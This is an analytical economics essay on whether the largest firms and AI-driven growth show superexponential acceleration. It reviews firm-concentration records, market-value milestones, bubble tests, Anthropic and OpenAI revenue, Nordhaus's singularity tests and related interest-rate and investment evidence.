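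It is hard to tell from size alone how much of a giant firm's growth came from acquisitions. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, found that average US firm size grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly because firms, especially very large ones, added establishments, but firms can either build these or buy them. Inequality between firms can also grow without mergers. In Sweden, the firm at the 75th percentile of sales had 7.4 times the sales of the firm at the 25th in 1997, and 12.2 times in 2017. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, attributes 89% of the rise in dispersion to growing differences among firms of the same age, mostly older ones, and the pattern remains when mergers and acquisitions are excluded.

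The Swedish figures describe the middle of the distribution, so they can't replace an estimate of the tail. If all firms followed a single power law, a ratio of 7.4 between those two percentiles would require a ζ of about 0.55, far below any of the tail estimates above.

### A ceiling on the largest firm's growth

A firm's value added is part of GDP, so its share can't exceed 100%. If a firm that produces 1% of GDP kept growing 5 percentage points faster than the economy, it would reach that limit in 92 years. Well before then, either the firm's growth would have to slow or the economy's growth would have to rise towards it.

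In the worked example, the largest firm's share of the total size of all firms rises from about 1.3% to 6.5%. The share grows fivefold rather than 13-fold because the other large firms also grow and raise the total. A falling ζ can therefore produce only a temporary acceleration relative to the economy.

Revenue and market value have different ceilings. Gabaix notes that Nokia's worldwide sales in 2003 equalled 26% of Finland's GDP, but this was not Nokia's share of Finnish production. Sales include the cost of supplies, and a multinational makes and sells some of its products abroad. A firm's revenue could therefore outgrow its home economy for a long time if the firm expands abroad or buys more from suppliers.

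### Testing several ranks at once

A better test follows the sizes of the firms at several fixed ranks, whichever firms hold them. The growth rate at rank r is

g_r = g_k + n/ζ + ln(N/r) · d(1/ζ)/dt

If ζ is constant, every rank grows at the same rate. A general acceleration among firms raises growth equally at all ranks, whereas a thickening tail raises it more at ranks nearer the top. The table applies this to the worked example. The last column gives the rough standard error of average growth over the 50 years, assuming luck at the two end dates is independent.

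| Rank | Growth over 50 years, relative to ordinary firms | Extra yearly growth at the start | At the end | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 4.3% | 6.2% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 6.8-fold | 3.2% | 4.6% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 4.6-fold | 2.6% | 3.7% | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 3.2-fold | 1.9% | 2.8% | 0.04 |

The sizes of lower-ranked firms are much less noisy, though these error estimates exclude recessions and other shocks that hit many firms together. Adding up the top 50 or 500 firms also reduces the noise, but by less. When ζ is 1, the largest firm typically accounts for about 22% of the top 50's total and 15% of the top 500's, so chance changes in its size still affect the total.

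The growth rates at each rank can go into the regression on the date that analysts use for whole economies. If growth rises over time, the next step is to test whether ζ has changed. Gabaix recommends a regression on the n largest firms:

ln(r − 1/2) = constant − ζ·ln S_r + error

Subtracting 1/2 from each firm's rank reduces the bias in small samples. With n firms, the standard error of ζ is ζ·√(2/n). Statistical software reports a much smaller one, because ranking the firms makes neighbouring errors similar. In Gabaix's example of 135 US metropolitan areas, the software gives 0.010 and the correct figure is about 0.12.

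With these errors, a fall in ζ from 1.2 to 1.0 is about 0.6 standard errors if the analyst has only the top 50 firms at each date, 2.0 with the top 500 and 6.4 with the top 5,000. The Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of firm sizes relative to a cutoff, would raise the figure for the top 500 to about 2.8, but Gabaix warns that it is typically less robust when the tail is not an exact power law. Since the US tail bends at the very top, an analyst should also add a squared term to the regression to check for curvature. If the curvature is large, the growth rates at each rank are more informative than a single ζ.

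Yearly estimates of ζ are not independent, because the list contains mostly the same firms from one year to the next. Fifty annual estimates therefore contain much less information than fifty independent samples, and comparing a few widely spaced dates is safer than treating each year as new evidence.

The test also needs data on both the largest firms and ordinary ones. A list of the 500 largest companies can show whether growth differs between rank 10 and rank 500, but not whether all 500 are growing faster than other firms. Official size tables cover ordinary firms, but the standard US series puts every firm with 10,000 or more employees into one class, which hides changes among the largest firms.

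## What the records of the largest firms show

No study appears to have directly tested the size of the largest firm for superexponential growth. Researchers have instead measured large firms' share of the economy, tracked the market value of the top few hundred companies, and tested stock indices for acceleration. The results differ because large firms' assets, sales, workforces and market values have grown at different rates.

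### Assets and sales

The longest record comes from US tax returns. Since 1918 the Internal Revenue Service has published tables that sort corporations into size classes. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised a century of these tables for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). At the boundary of each size class, they divided the average size of the firms above it by the boundary, then drew a smooth curve through these ratios to estimate the share of the top 1%. Adding up the top classes instead gives almost identical results.

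The table shows their main findings. The last column gives the extra yearly growth the top group needed to produce each change in share.

| Measure | Group | Share at start | Share at end | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Top 1% of corporations | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) | 0.4% |
| Assets | Top 0.1% of corporations | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) | 0.7% |
| Sales | Top 1% of corporations | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) | 0.5% |
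| Net income | Top 1% of corporations | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) | 0.5% |
| Manufacturing assets | 100 largest manufacturers | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) | about 1.4% |

Large firms have therefore outgrown the rest for a century, but by modest margins. Whether the margin has widened depends on whether the top 1% is compared with all corporations or with the other 99%. The next table gives the group's growth relative to each, based on its average asset share in five decades.

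| Change between decades | Asset share of the top 1% | Extra growth relative to all | Extra growth relative to the other 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1950s | 72% to 74% | 0.1% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 1950s to 1970s | 74% to 85% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 1970s to 1990s | 85% to 93% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 1990s to 2010s | 93% to 97% | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Growth relative to all corporations has to slow as the share approaches 100%, which partly explains the fall in the third column. The last column, which has no such ceiling, shows the gap widening until the late twentieth century and then levelling off. However, because of rounding alone, the value for the final period could be anywhere from 3.3% to 5.8%.

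The share held by a fixed percentage of firms is also a poor measure of the largest firm's size, because the number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010. The top 0.1% therefore grew from about 460 firms to about 5,800. Its average member held about 0.10% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and only 0.015% recently. Kwon and colleagues checked for this problem by following a fixed number of firms. The sales share of the 5,000 largest businesses rose much like that of the top 0.1%, so the growing number of firms does not explain the broad trend.

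The trend toward concentration may not extend to the very largest firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a few of the largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. The tax tables can't show whether this is so, because they don't identify individual firms and, since the 1980s, their top class has sometimes included many companies. The rules for combining a parent company with its subsidiaries on one tax return also changed several times. From 1934 to 1941, the law prohibited combined returns for most corporations, which would have made large groups look smaller. However, concentration rose under each set of rules.

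The revenue of the largest firms suggests no acceleration. General Motors topped the first Fortune 500 list with 1954 sales of $9.8 billion, about 2.5% of US GDP. Walmart's worldwide revenue of $681 billion in the year to January 2025 was about 2.3% of GDP. Over seven decades, the largest company's revenue grew about as fast as the economy. Carvalho and Grassi put Walmart's US sales alone at 1.9% of GDP in 2014.

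Concentration has risen in other countries too. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) collected official tables of firms by size for ten economies outside the United States. They found that in the six countries with sales data, including the United States, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. In Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, the top 1% held about 40% of equity capital in the early 1900s and more than 70% in recent decades.

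In some of these records, the rise in the largest firms' share slows. Ma and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier draft that the top 1% of firms in Germany and Austria had about 40% of sales in the 1920s, 60% by the 1970s and 70% by the 2010s. On these rounded figures, the top firms outgrew the other 99% by about 1.6% a year up to the 1970s and 1.1% a year after that. In Australia, the top firms' share of net income stopped rising around 2000.

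The timing also differs by industry and country. Large manufacturers gained most in the early twentieth century in the United States, Britain and Germany, but much later in South Korea, where the share of manufacturing sales held by the 100 largest rose from about 20% in the early 1970s to 45% in the early 2010s. In services and retail, large firms gained mostly in recent decades. A national total can keep rising because large firms grow in one industry after another, even if growth doesn't keep accelerating in any of them.

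### Employment

Large firms' share of employment has grown much less than their share of sales. Ma and colleagues find that, across the countries with data, the largest 1% of firms by number of employees accounted for roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. In retail and wholesale trade, however, the concentration of employment rose almost as much as that of sales.

The average share is stable, but some national shares have changed. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* shows the French share falling from near 65% around 1970 to about 55% in 2020, while the Swiss share rose from about 40% in the 1930s to 47%. The US share moved between roughly 50% and 60% after 1980 and ended near the top of that range, which agrees with Chen's finding that the US size distribution has become more unequal. Even a rise from 50% to 60% over 40 years, however,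 would require only 0.5% of extra growth a year.

The largest single employer's share of American workers shows little trend either. U.S. Steel had about 168,000 employees in 1902, or 0.6% of American workers. The Bell telephone system had about a million in the early 1980s, or 1.0%. The largest employer in Axtell's 1997 data had at most about 0.6%, and Walmart now has about 1.6 million employees in the United States, or 1.0%. The largest employer's share has risen slightly since 1902, but not since the 1980s.

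Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms have expanded through automation, which raises output and capital without adding workers in proportion. Cheaper machines would help large firms most if those firms can more easily cover the fixed cost of automating. As evidence, they report that capital per worker rose much more in US manufacturing than in trade, where jobs did become concentrated in large firms. If they are right, employment understates the growth of the largest firms' production. The choice of measure still matters for a test of superexponential growth, because the largest firms' capital could be accelerating while their employment is not.

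### Market value

Market value has grown fastest. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier reported that the market value of large US companies rose sixfold after inflation between 1980 and 2003. That is 8.1% a year, compared with about 3% for the economy.

Two end dates can't show whether growth accelerated, and much of the sixfold rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Robert Shiller's ratio of US share prices to the previous ten years' average earnings rose from about 9 at the start of 1980 to 23 at the start of 2003, a factor of 2.6. Dividing the sixfold rise by 2.6 leaves a factor of 2.3, or about 3.7% a year, close to the growth of the economy. This split is rough because Shiller's ratio covers the whole S&P 500 and averages earnings over a decade.

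The choice of end date can easily change the measured growth in firm value. Gabaix, Landier and Julien Sauvagnat found in a later paper that average firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and rose by 19% between 2009 and 2011, leaving it almost unchanged over the four years.

People usually cite a series of milestones for the most valuable company. The table lists some of them for US companies and also gives each value as a percentage of that year's US GDP.

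| Company and date | Value | Relative to US GDP | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, 1901 | $1.4 billion | 6–7% | – |
| IBM, end of 1967 | $35 billion | 4% | 5% |
| Microsoft, December 1999 | $620 billion | 6% | 9% |
| ExxonMobil, September 2010 | $314 billion | 2% | −6% |
| Apple, August 2018 | $1 trillion | 5% | 16% |
| Apple, January 2022 | $3 trillion | 12% | 38% |
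| Nvidia, October 2025 | $5 trillion | 16% | 14% |

The U.S. Steel figure is not quite comparable with the others, because it includes about $300 million of bonds and counts the shares at face value. Even so, the largest company was worth about as much relative to the economy in 1999 as in 1901. The value of the largest company outgrew GDP by almost 4% a year from 1999 to 2025, and by about 14% a year from 2010 to 2025. An analyst can therefore find either a century without relative growth or a sharp recent rise, depending on the starting year.

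Milestones are a poor sample because people record the date when a company first reaches a threshold, which is often during a boom, and seldom record the low points between thresholds. A list of record highs can never show a fall, and the 2010 row shows one only because it isn't a milestone.

Round-number milestones also create a false impression of acceleration. The largest company's value rose from $1 trillion to $5 trillion in a little over seven years, an average of 25% a year. At a constant 25%, the second trillion would take 3.1 years, the third 1.8, the fourth 1.3 and the fifth 1.0. The gaps shrink even though growth is exponential, because each extra trillion is a smaller percentage increase. The actual gaps were 2.0, 1.4, 3.5 and 0.3 years, which show no steady pattern. Milestones that double each time would avoid this problem, and values recorded on the same day every year would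 be better still.

### Testing for an explosive root

Econometricians have a formal test for accelerating prices. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015), Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed it to date stock market booms. Johansen and Sornette had fitted curves to the levels of stock indices, but this test works on period-to-period changes, so it allows for lasting shocks. For a price, it uses the regression

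Δp_t = a + β·p_(t−1) + ψ_1·Δp_(t−1) + … + ψ_k·Δp_(t−k) + e_t

Here p is the logarithm of the price, so Δp is the price's growth rate. The terms with ψ allow for short-lived effects of earlier growth, and e is the shock. The null hypothesis is β = 0, which makes the log price a random walk with at most a small drift. The alternative is a positive β, which econometricians call an explosive root, so the test uses the right tail of the distribution. Economists usually test for a negative β, which would mean that prices return to an average.

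A positive β means that the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the price, as in the double-exponential pattern. Suppose β is 0.02 a month and the price is growing by 1% a month. The price doubles in about 43 months, and by then it is growing by 2.4% a month. At a steady 1%, doubling would have taken 69 months.

The test has to use the logarithm of the price. With the price itself, β would be positive whenever the yearly increase was proportional to the price, so ordinary exponential growth, such as that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate, would count as explosive.

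A single regression on the whole record would miss most booms, because a price that soars and then crashes looks on average as if it returns to its mean. Phillips and colleagues therefore search over many windows:

1. They choose a month and treat it as the end of the data.
2. They run the regression on every window that ends in that month, from a minimum length up to the whole record so far.
3. They keep the largest t-statistic for β and compare it with a critical value from simulated random walks that went through the same search.
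4. They move the end date forward by a month and repeat.

An explosive episode begins when the largest statistic rises above the critical value and ends when it falls back below. The test's minimum window is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, where T is the number of observations. For 140 years of monthly data, this is about seven and a half years. An earlier version of the test started every window at the first observation, so it was likely to miss a second boom after the first had collapsed.

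A test for explosive growth, applied to the ratio of prices to dividends in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010, identified main booms from October 1879 to April 1880, November 1928 to October 1929, January to April 1955, June 1986 to September 1987, and November 1995 to August 2001. These add up to about nine years out of 140. Explosive growth in US share valuations has therefore been real but temporary, and extrapolating it during any of these booms would have given a bad long-range forecast.

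If prices and dividends accelerate together, the ratio of prices to dividends stays flat and the test finds nothing. That is sensible when looking for bubbles, but a test of whether firms' production is accelerating needs to detect that shared acceleration, so it should also cover the logarithm of profits or dividends. Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu did this in 2011 for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, and found explosive growth in the logarithm of prices during the 1990s but not in the logarithm of dividends.

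Microsoft's market value and profit also diverged. Its market value did not regain its December 1999 level until 2017, although its yearly profit had more than doubled by then. The growth in profit was offset by a fall in the ratio of market value to profit.

A rejection of the null has other possible causes. If growth jumps from one steady rate to a higher one within a window, it is faster when the price is higher, so β comes out positive. A change in volatility can also produce false alarms, and David Harvey and colleagues proposed a simulation-based correction for this in 2016. The test can also flag a crash, because a price that falls faster and faster moves away from its average at an increasing rate. Phillips and colleagues' method flagged the financial crisis of 2008–2009 for this reason.

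### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most striking recent growth is in the revenue of two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither is close to being the largest firm by revenue. Both are extreme cases of growth, so using them as evidence means choosing firms after they have boomed.

Most public figures are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion by that date. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put its run rate at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and just over $20 billion for 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About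 $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months.

The table shows how many times larger revenue became in each period, scaled to a full year where the period was shorter.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Larger of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 14 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
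| End of 2025 to October 2026 | 14 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Neither company's annual growth multiple has risen steadily. OpenAI has roughly tripled its revenue each year and Anthropic has multiplied its revenue by about ten, so both have grown close to exponentially. But a plot of the leading AI company's revenue would show superexponential growth, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. A plot of their combined revenue would show it too, because the faster-growing company became a larger part of the total.

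Accounting revenue gives a similar result for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing put third-quarter revenue at 86 times that of late 2024. This implies revenue of about $0.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and an annualized growth multiple of about 13 from then to the third quarter of 2025.

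Growth rates over shorter periods vary much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a run rate of $4 billion for July 2025, and Futurum Group gives one of $47 billion for late May 2026. With these added, the record has five intervals, in which revenue grew by factors of about 14, 11, 6, 57 and 4 per year. A regression of the logarithm of these factors on the date gives a slope slightly below zero, by about a quarter of its standard error. Even with data only up to May 2026, when growth was fastest, the slope was just 0.6 standard errors above zero. Five intervals are too few to rule out a large trend in either direction.

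Quarterly revenue growth has slowed since then. Nolan reports that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The dollar increase also fell, from nearly $7 billion to $5.4 billion. Lower prices and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which is too little to explain the slowdown.

A company's measured growth can depend as much on what it counts as revenue as on what it sells. On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. From $20 billion at the end of 2025, the first figure implies growth of about 5.3 times a year and the second 3.4 times. An analyst using the first would have concluded that OpenAI's growth had sped up sharply.

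Anthropic records sales through cloud companies before subtracting the cloud company's share. If a firm starts selling half its output this way, and the partner keeps 20% of the price, its reported revenue rises by about 12% without any increase in what it receives. That is small compared with tenfold growth, but it would raise a yearly growth multiple from 3.0 to 3.4. Because the shift happens once, it can't keep raising the multiple year after year.

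A new product that grows faster than the rest of the company can also speed up total growth until its own growth slows. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch in 2025. Products following overlapping S-curves could have produced the burst of growth in early 2026 and the slowdown after it.

A single S-curve is harder to rule out as an explanation of the whole record. In a logistic curve, the standard version, percentage growth falls from the start, but so slowly at first that the curve looks exponential. If Anthropic's revenue followed such a curve, with initial growth of tenfold a year and an illustrative ceiling of $1 trillion, it would have grown 9.3-fold over the past year to reach $81 billion. That is too close to tenfold to distinguish in these data. Revenue would then grow 5.8-fold over the next year and 1.9-fold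 over the year after, reaching about $900 billion. Exponential growth at tenfold a year would bring it to $8.1 trillion over the same two years.

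## Early signs of an acceleration caused by AI

AI companies' revenue can multiply for years while the whole economy grows at its usual pace, and a trend in national growth takes decades to detect. Some economists therefore look for changes that would have to accompany an acceleration, such as machines doing a growing share of production. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus ran the best-known tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published in a journal in 2021), to see whether information technology will soon push US growth above 20% a year. He calls such growth a singularity, although it does not involve infinite output.

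### How better computers could raise growth

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital. Labour grows slowly, at rate n. The productivity of information capital, A, grows at a constant and much faster rate h. Output then grows at

g = α·(h + g_K) + (1 − α)·n

where g_K is the growth in the amount of capital and α is capital's share of income. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital:

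α/(1 − α) ∝ (A·K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share falls towards zero, and growth slows to n however good computers become. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays constant and growth is exponential. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100% and labour stops limiting output. Growth then approaches

g = h + s·c·e^(h·t) − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, c is a constant and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. The middle term rises by a constant percentage each year, so growth is superexponential. It resembles the double-exponential pattern.

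Growth accelerates in the model even though h is constant, so AI does not have to do research. The acceleration comes from people reinvesting output in machines that keep improving and require hardly any workers, but it can be very slow. With σ = 1.25, raising capital's share from one third to 80% requires about 33,000 times as much effective capital (A·K) per worker. In Nordhaus's simulation with that σ and h = 10%, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years.

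Growth could also rise if consumers spent a growing share of their money on goods that computers make cheaper, but it could at most approach the growth rate of those goods. Nordhaus compared US spending and prices across up to 90 categories since 1929. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 such categories tended to take a larger share, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

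### Nordhaus's six tests

The table lists each test of the production model. The newer figures come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| US series | Reading needed for acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, 1948–2014 | Above 1 | Ambiguous: 0.66 to 1.12 | No regular updates |
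| TFP growth, 1890–2014 | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | No break by mid-2026 |
| Capital's share of income, 1948–2015 | Rising towards 100% | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 47.3% in late 2026, a record |
| Capital relative to output, 1960–2012 | Rising faster and faster | Negative: down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | No regular updates |
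| Information capital's share of all capital, 1960–2012 | Rising towards 100% | Positive: up from 4.6% to 10.1% | Still rising |
| Productivity growth outside information technology, 1987–2014 | Rising across many industries | Negative | No regular updates |

Two of the six tests were weakly positive, and Nordhaus extended their trends to estimate when a singularity would occur. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its pace since 2000, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

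A decade of new data has barely changed the first date, when capital's share of output would reach 80%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of output in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% is capital's share as Nordhaus defines it. If it grew by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, or 2096. However, a straight-line projection assumes that the change won't speed up, so neither date is good evidence against a sudden acceleration.

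The elasticity of substitution (σ) matters most in the theory but is the hardest to estimate. If capital's share rises, firms may be replacing workers easily (a high σ), or new technology may favour capital. Nordhaus's estimates of σ for 1948–2014 are slightly above 1 when the model has no trend in technology and well below 1 when it includes one.

The predicted direction of the capital-output ratio also depends on how statisticians measure capital. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise if they measure capital by how much it can do. In the accelerating phase of the model, output per unit of uncorrected capital grows at rate h, so the ratio of uncorrected capital to output falls. A decline in the official ratio could therefore mean that there is no acceleration, or that there is one but statisticians have missed improvements in computers.

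The last test is whether such errors hide rapid progress. If computers improved much faster than official figures show, airlines and other businesses that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration of this kind. Consumer products are harder to check because they are not used to produce other goods, where the missing improvement would show up. Nordhaus estimated that consumer spending on information technology was 2.5% of GDP and that official figures understated its productivity growth by at most 10 points a year. The 2017 text gives the hidden growth as 0.025 points a year, but multiplying the two figures gives 0.25 points. That is still too little to hide a large acceleration, although it could explain a noticeable part of the productivity slowdown.

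The model also predicts that wages accelerate even as workers' share of income shrinks. Real wage growth in the United States instead slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2013.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* follows 12 US indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. The table shows its readings on 1 July 2026.

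| Indicator | Why it should rise | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labour no longer limits production | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Machines replace hours of work | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | People expect to be richer, and capital earns more | Mild evidence |
| Capital's share of income | Production shifts from workers to machines | Strong evidence |
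| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Machines make machines without workers | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any industry | Same reason | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Firms invest in computing | Mild evidence |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Software becomes more important | Mild evidence |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Same reason | Strong evidence |
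| Growth in energy use | Machines and computing need energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Same reason | Mild evidence |

The network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a factory pays 30% of its revenue to capital, 30% to workers and 40% to a parts maker, which in turn pays 60% of its revenue to capital and 40% to workers. The factory's adjusted share is 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 54%. At 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without paid labour at any stage. Electronics matters most because it produces the computers that AI runs on. Its adjusted share has been flat or slightly falling.

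To rate an indicator, Stanford fits a linear trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows neighbouring errors to be correlated. It then simulates what the series would have done if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones, but Stanford found two strong and four mild.

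But the comparison holds the trend flat after 2010, so any series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The two strong readings are capital's share of income and the share of software and research. Both were already rising before 2019, and Stanford describes each as continuing its historical trend. They are evidence of a long shift towards capital and software, but give little reason to think that AI has sped it up. Several indicators also measure nearly the same thing, so six positive readings are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

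### What interest rates can show

Interest rates are attractive as a test because they depend on what people expect, so they could rise years before growth does. Chow and co-authors set out the argument formally in 2025. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The textbook version is

r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate on a safe loan, g is expected growth in consumption, ρ is impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate by 8 points.

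In May 2026, 30-year inflation-indexed US government bonds yielded 2.7% above inflation. Taken at face value with γ = 1, this yield rules out expected growth above 2.7% a year over the next three decades, even if people aren't impatient at all.

The main objection is that this rule assumes people are certain about growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy in which large productivity booms may or may not arrive. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors want safe bonds in case the boom never comes, which holds that rate down, while the return they demand on shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

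After an enormous boom, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of such a boom therefore lowers the price of a safe bond by at most 10%. On a 30-year bond, this adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the annual interest rate, however large the boom. Even a 50% chance adds at most 2.3 points. So a moderate interest rate is good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but it can't show that they consider it very unlikely.

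Higher interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence of an acceleration. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* raised its reading of rates from neutral in an earlier version to mild evidence by July. But part of any increase could come from the investment boom itself. The boom adds demand to an economy that already has full employment and above-target inflation, which leads the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Fear of a catastrophe could raise rates too, since people save less if they doubt they will live to spend the money.

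Nordhaus writes that interest rates would fall to zero as superintelligent capital speeds up growth, whereas Stanford expects them to rise. A fall is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's own equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and so should earn a higher return, which fits Stanford's prediction better.

### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter also estimate how productive AI would have to be for companies' spending on it to pay off. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on data centres and other capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies forecast a total of about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

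In their model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, firms buy enough capital to increase their stock m-fold, then replace what wears out. Total investment over four years, I, therefore gives

m = (I/K0 + 1 − δ)/(1 + 3δ)

Capital wears out at δ = 25% a year, so 2022 spending implies an initial stock K0 of $155 billion/0.25 = $620 billion. Total spending for 2024–2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, m would be 2.4.

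The spending would need this 2.7-fold boom to break even, and nobody has observed one. The estimate assumes that the five companies together are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be too optimistic, as they were in the late 1990s, when companies laid too much fibre-optic cable. Companies could also overinvest because each hopes to win a market that can't support them all. Calculating m separately for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor, gives values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The spending therefore still implies a boom if the companies are overinvesting to compete, but not if they are all too optimistic.

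The boom applies only to the AI sector, which the paper puts at about 3% of output before the boom. Multiplying that sector by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The paper's higher forecasts, of up to 58%, come from assuming a 50% chance of another boom in each of 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose that probability to represent maximum uncertainty, so the investment data do not support it directly. After 2030, the model assumes a 4% chance each year of another boom of the same size, which makes the AI sector's productivity grow exponentially on average.

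Future spending can help distinguish one boom from several. After a single 2.7-fold rise, the five companies would need only about $417 billion a year to replace worn-out capital, less than half of their estimated spending in 2027. If they keep spending far more than that for years and earn a normal return, productivity must have kept rising. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, but it includes companies and power systems that the $417 billion estimate leaves out.

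### AI's effect on measured productivity

Official productivity figures do not yet show a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

Measured productivity growth is higher than in the previous cycle, but the improvement is small compared with normal variation. If annual growth in hourly productivity has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rise from 1.5% over 12 years to 2.3% over almost seven is only about 1.1 standard errors. Revisions add uncertainty. The first estimate of the latest yearly figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the current one.

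The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far. They still expect large effects eventually, since most firms use AI little or not at all.

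Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. This could explain why the gains have been slow to appear, but it also means measured growth will speed up temporarily as the early costs end, even if the technology raises productivity only once.

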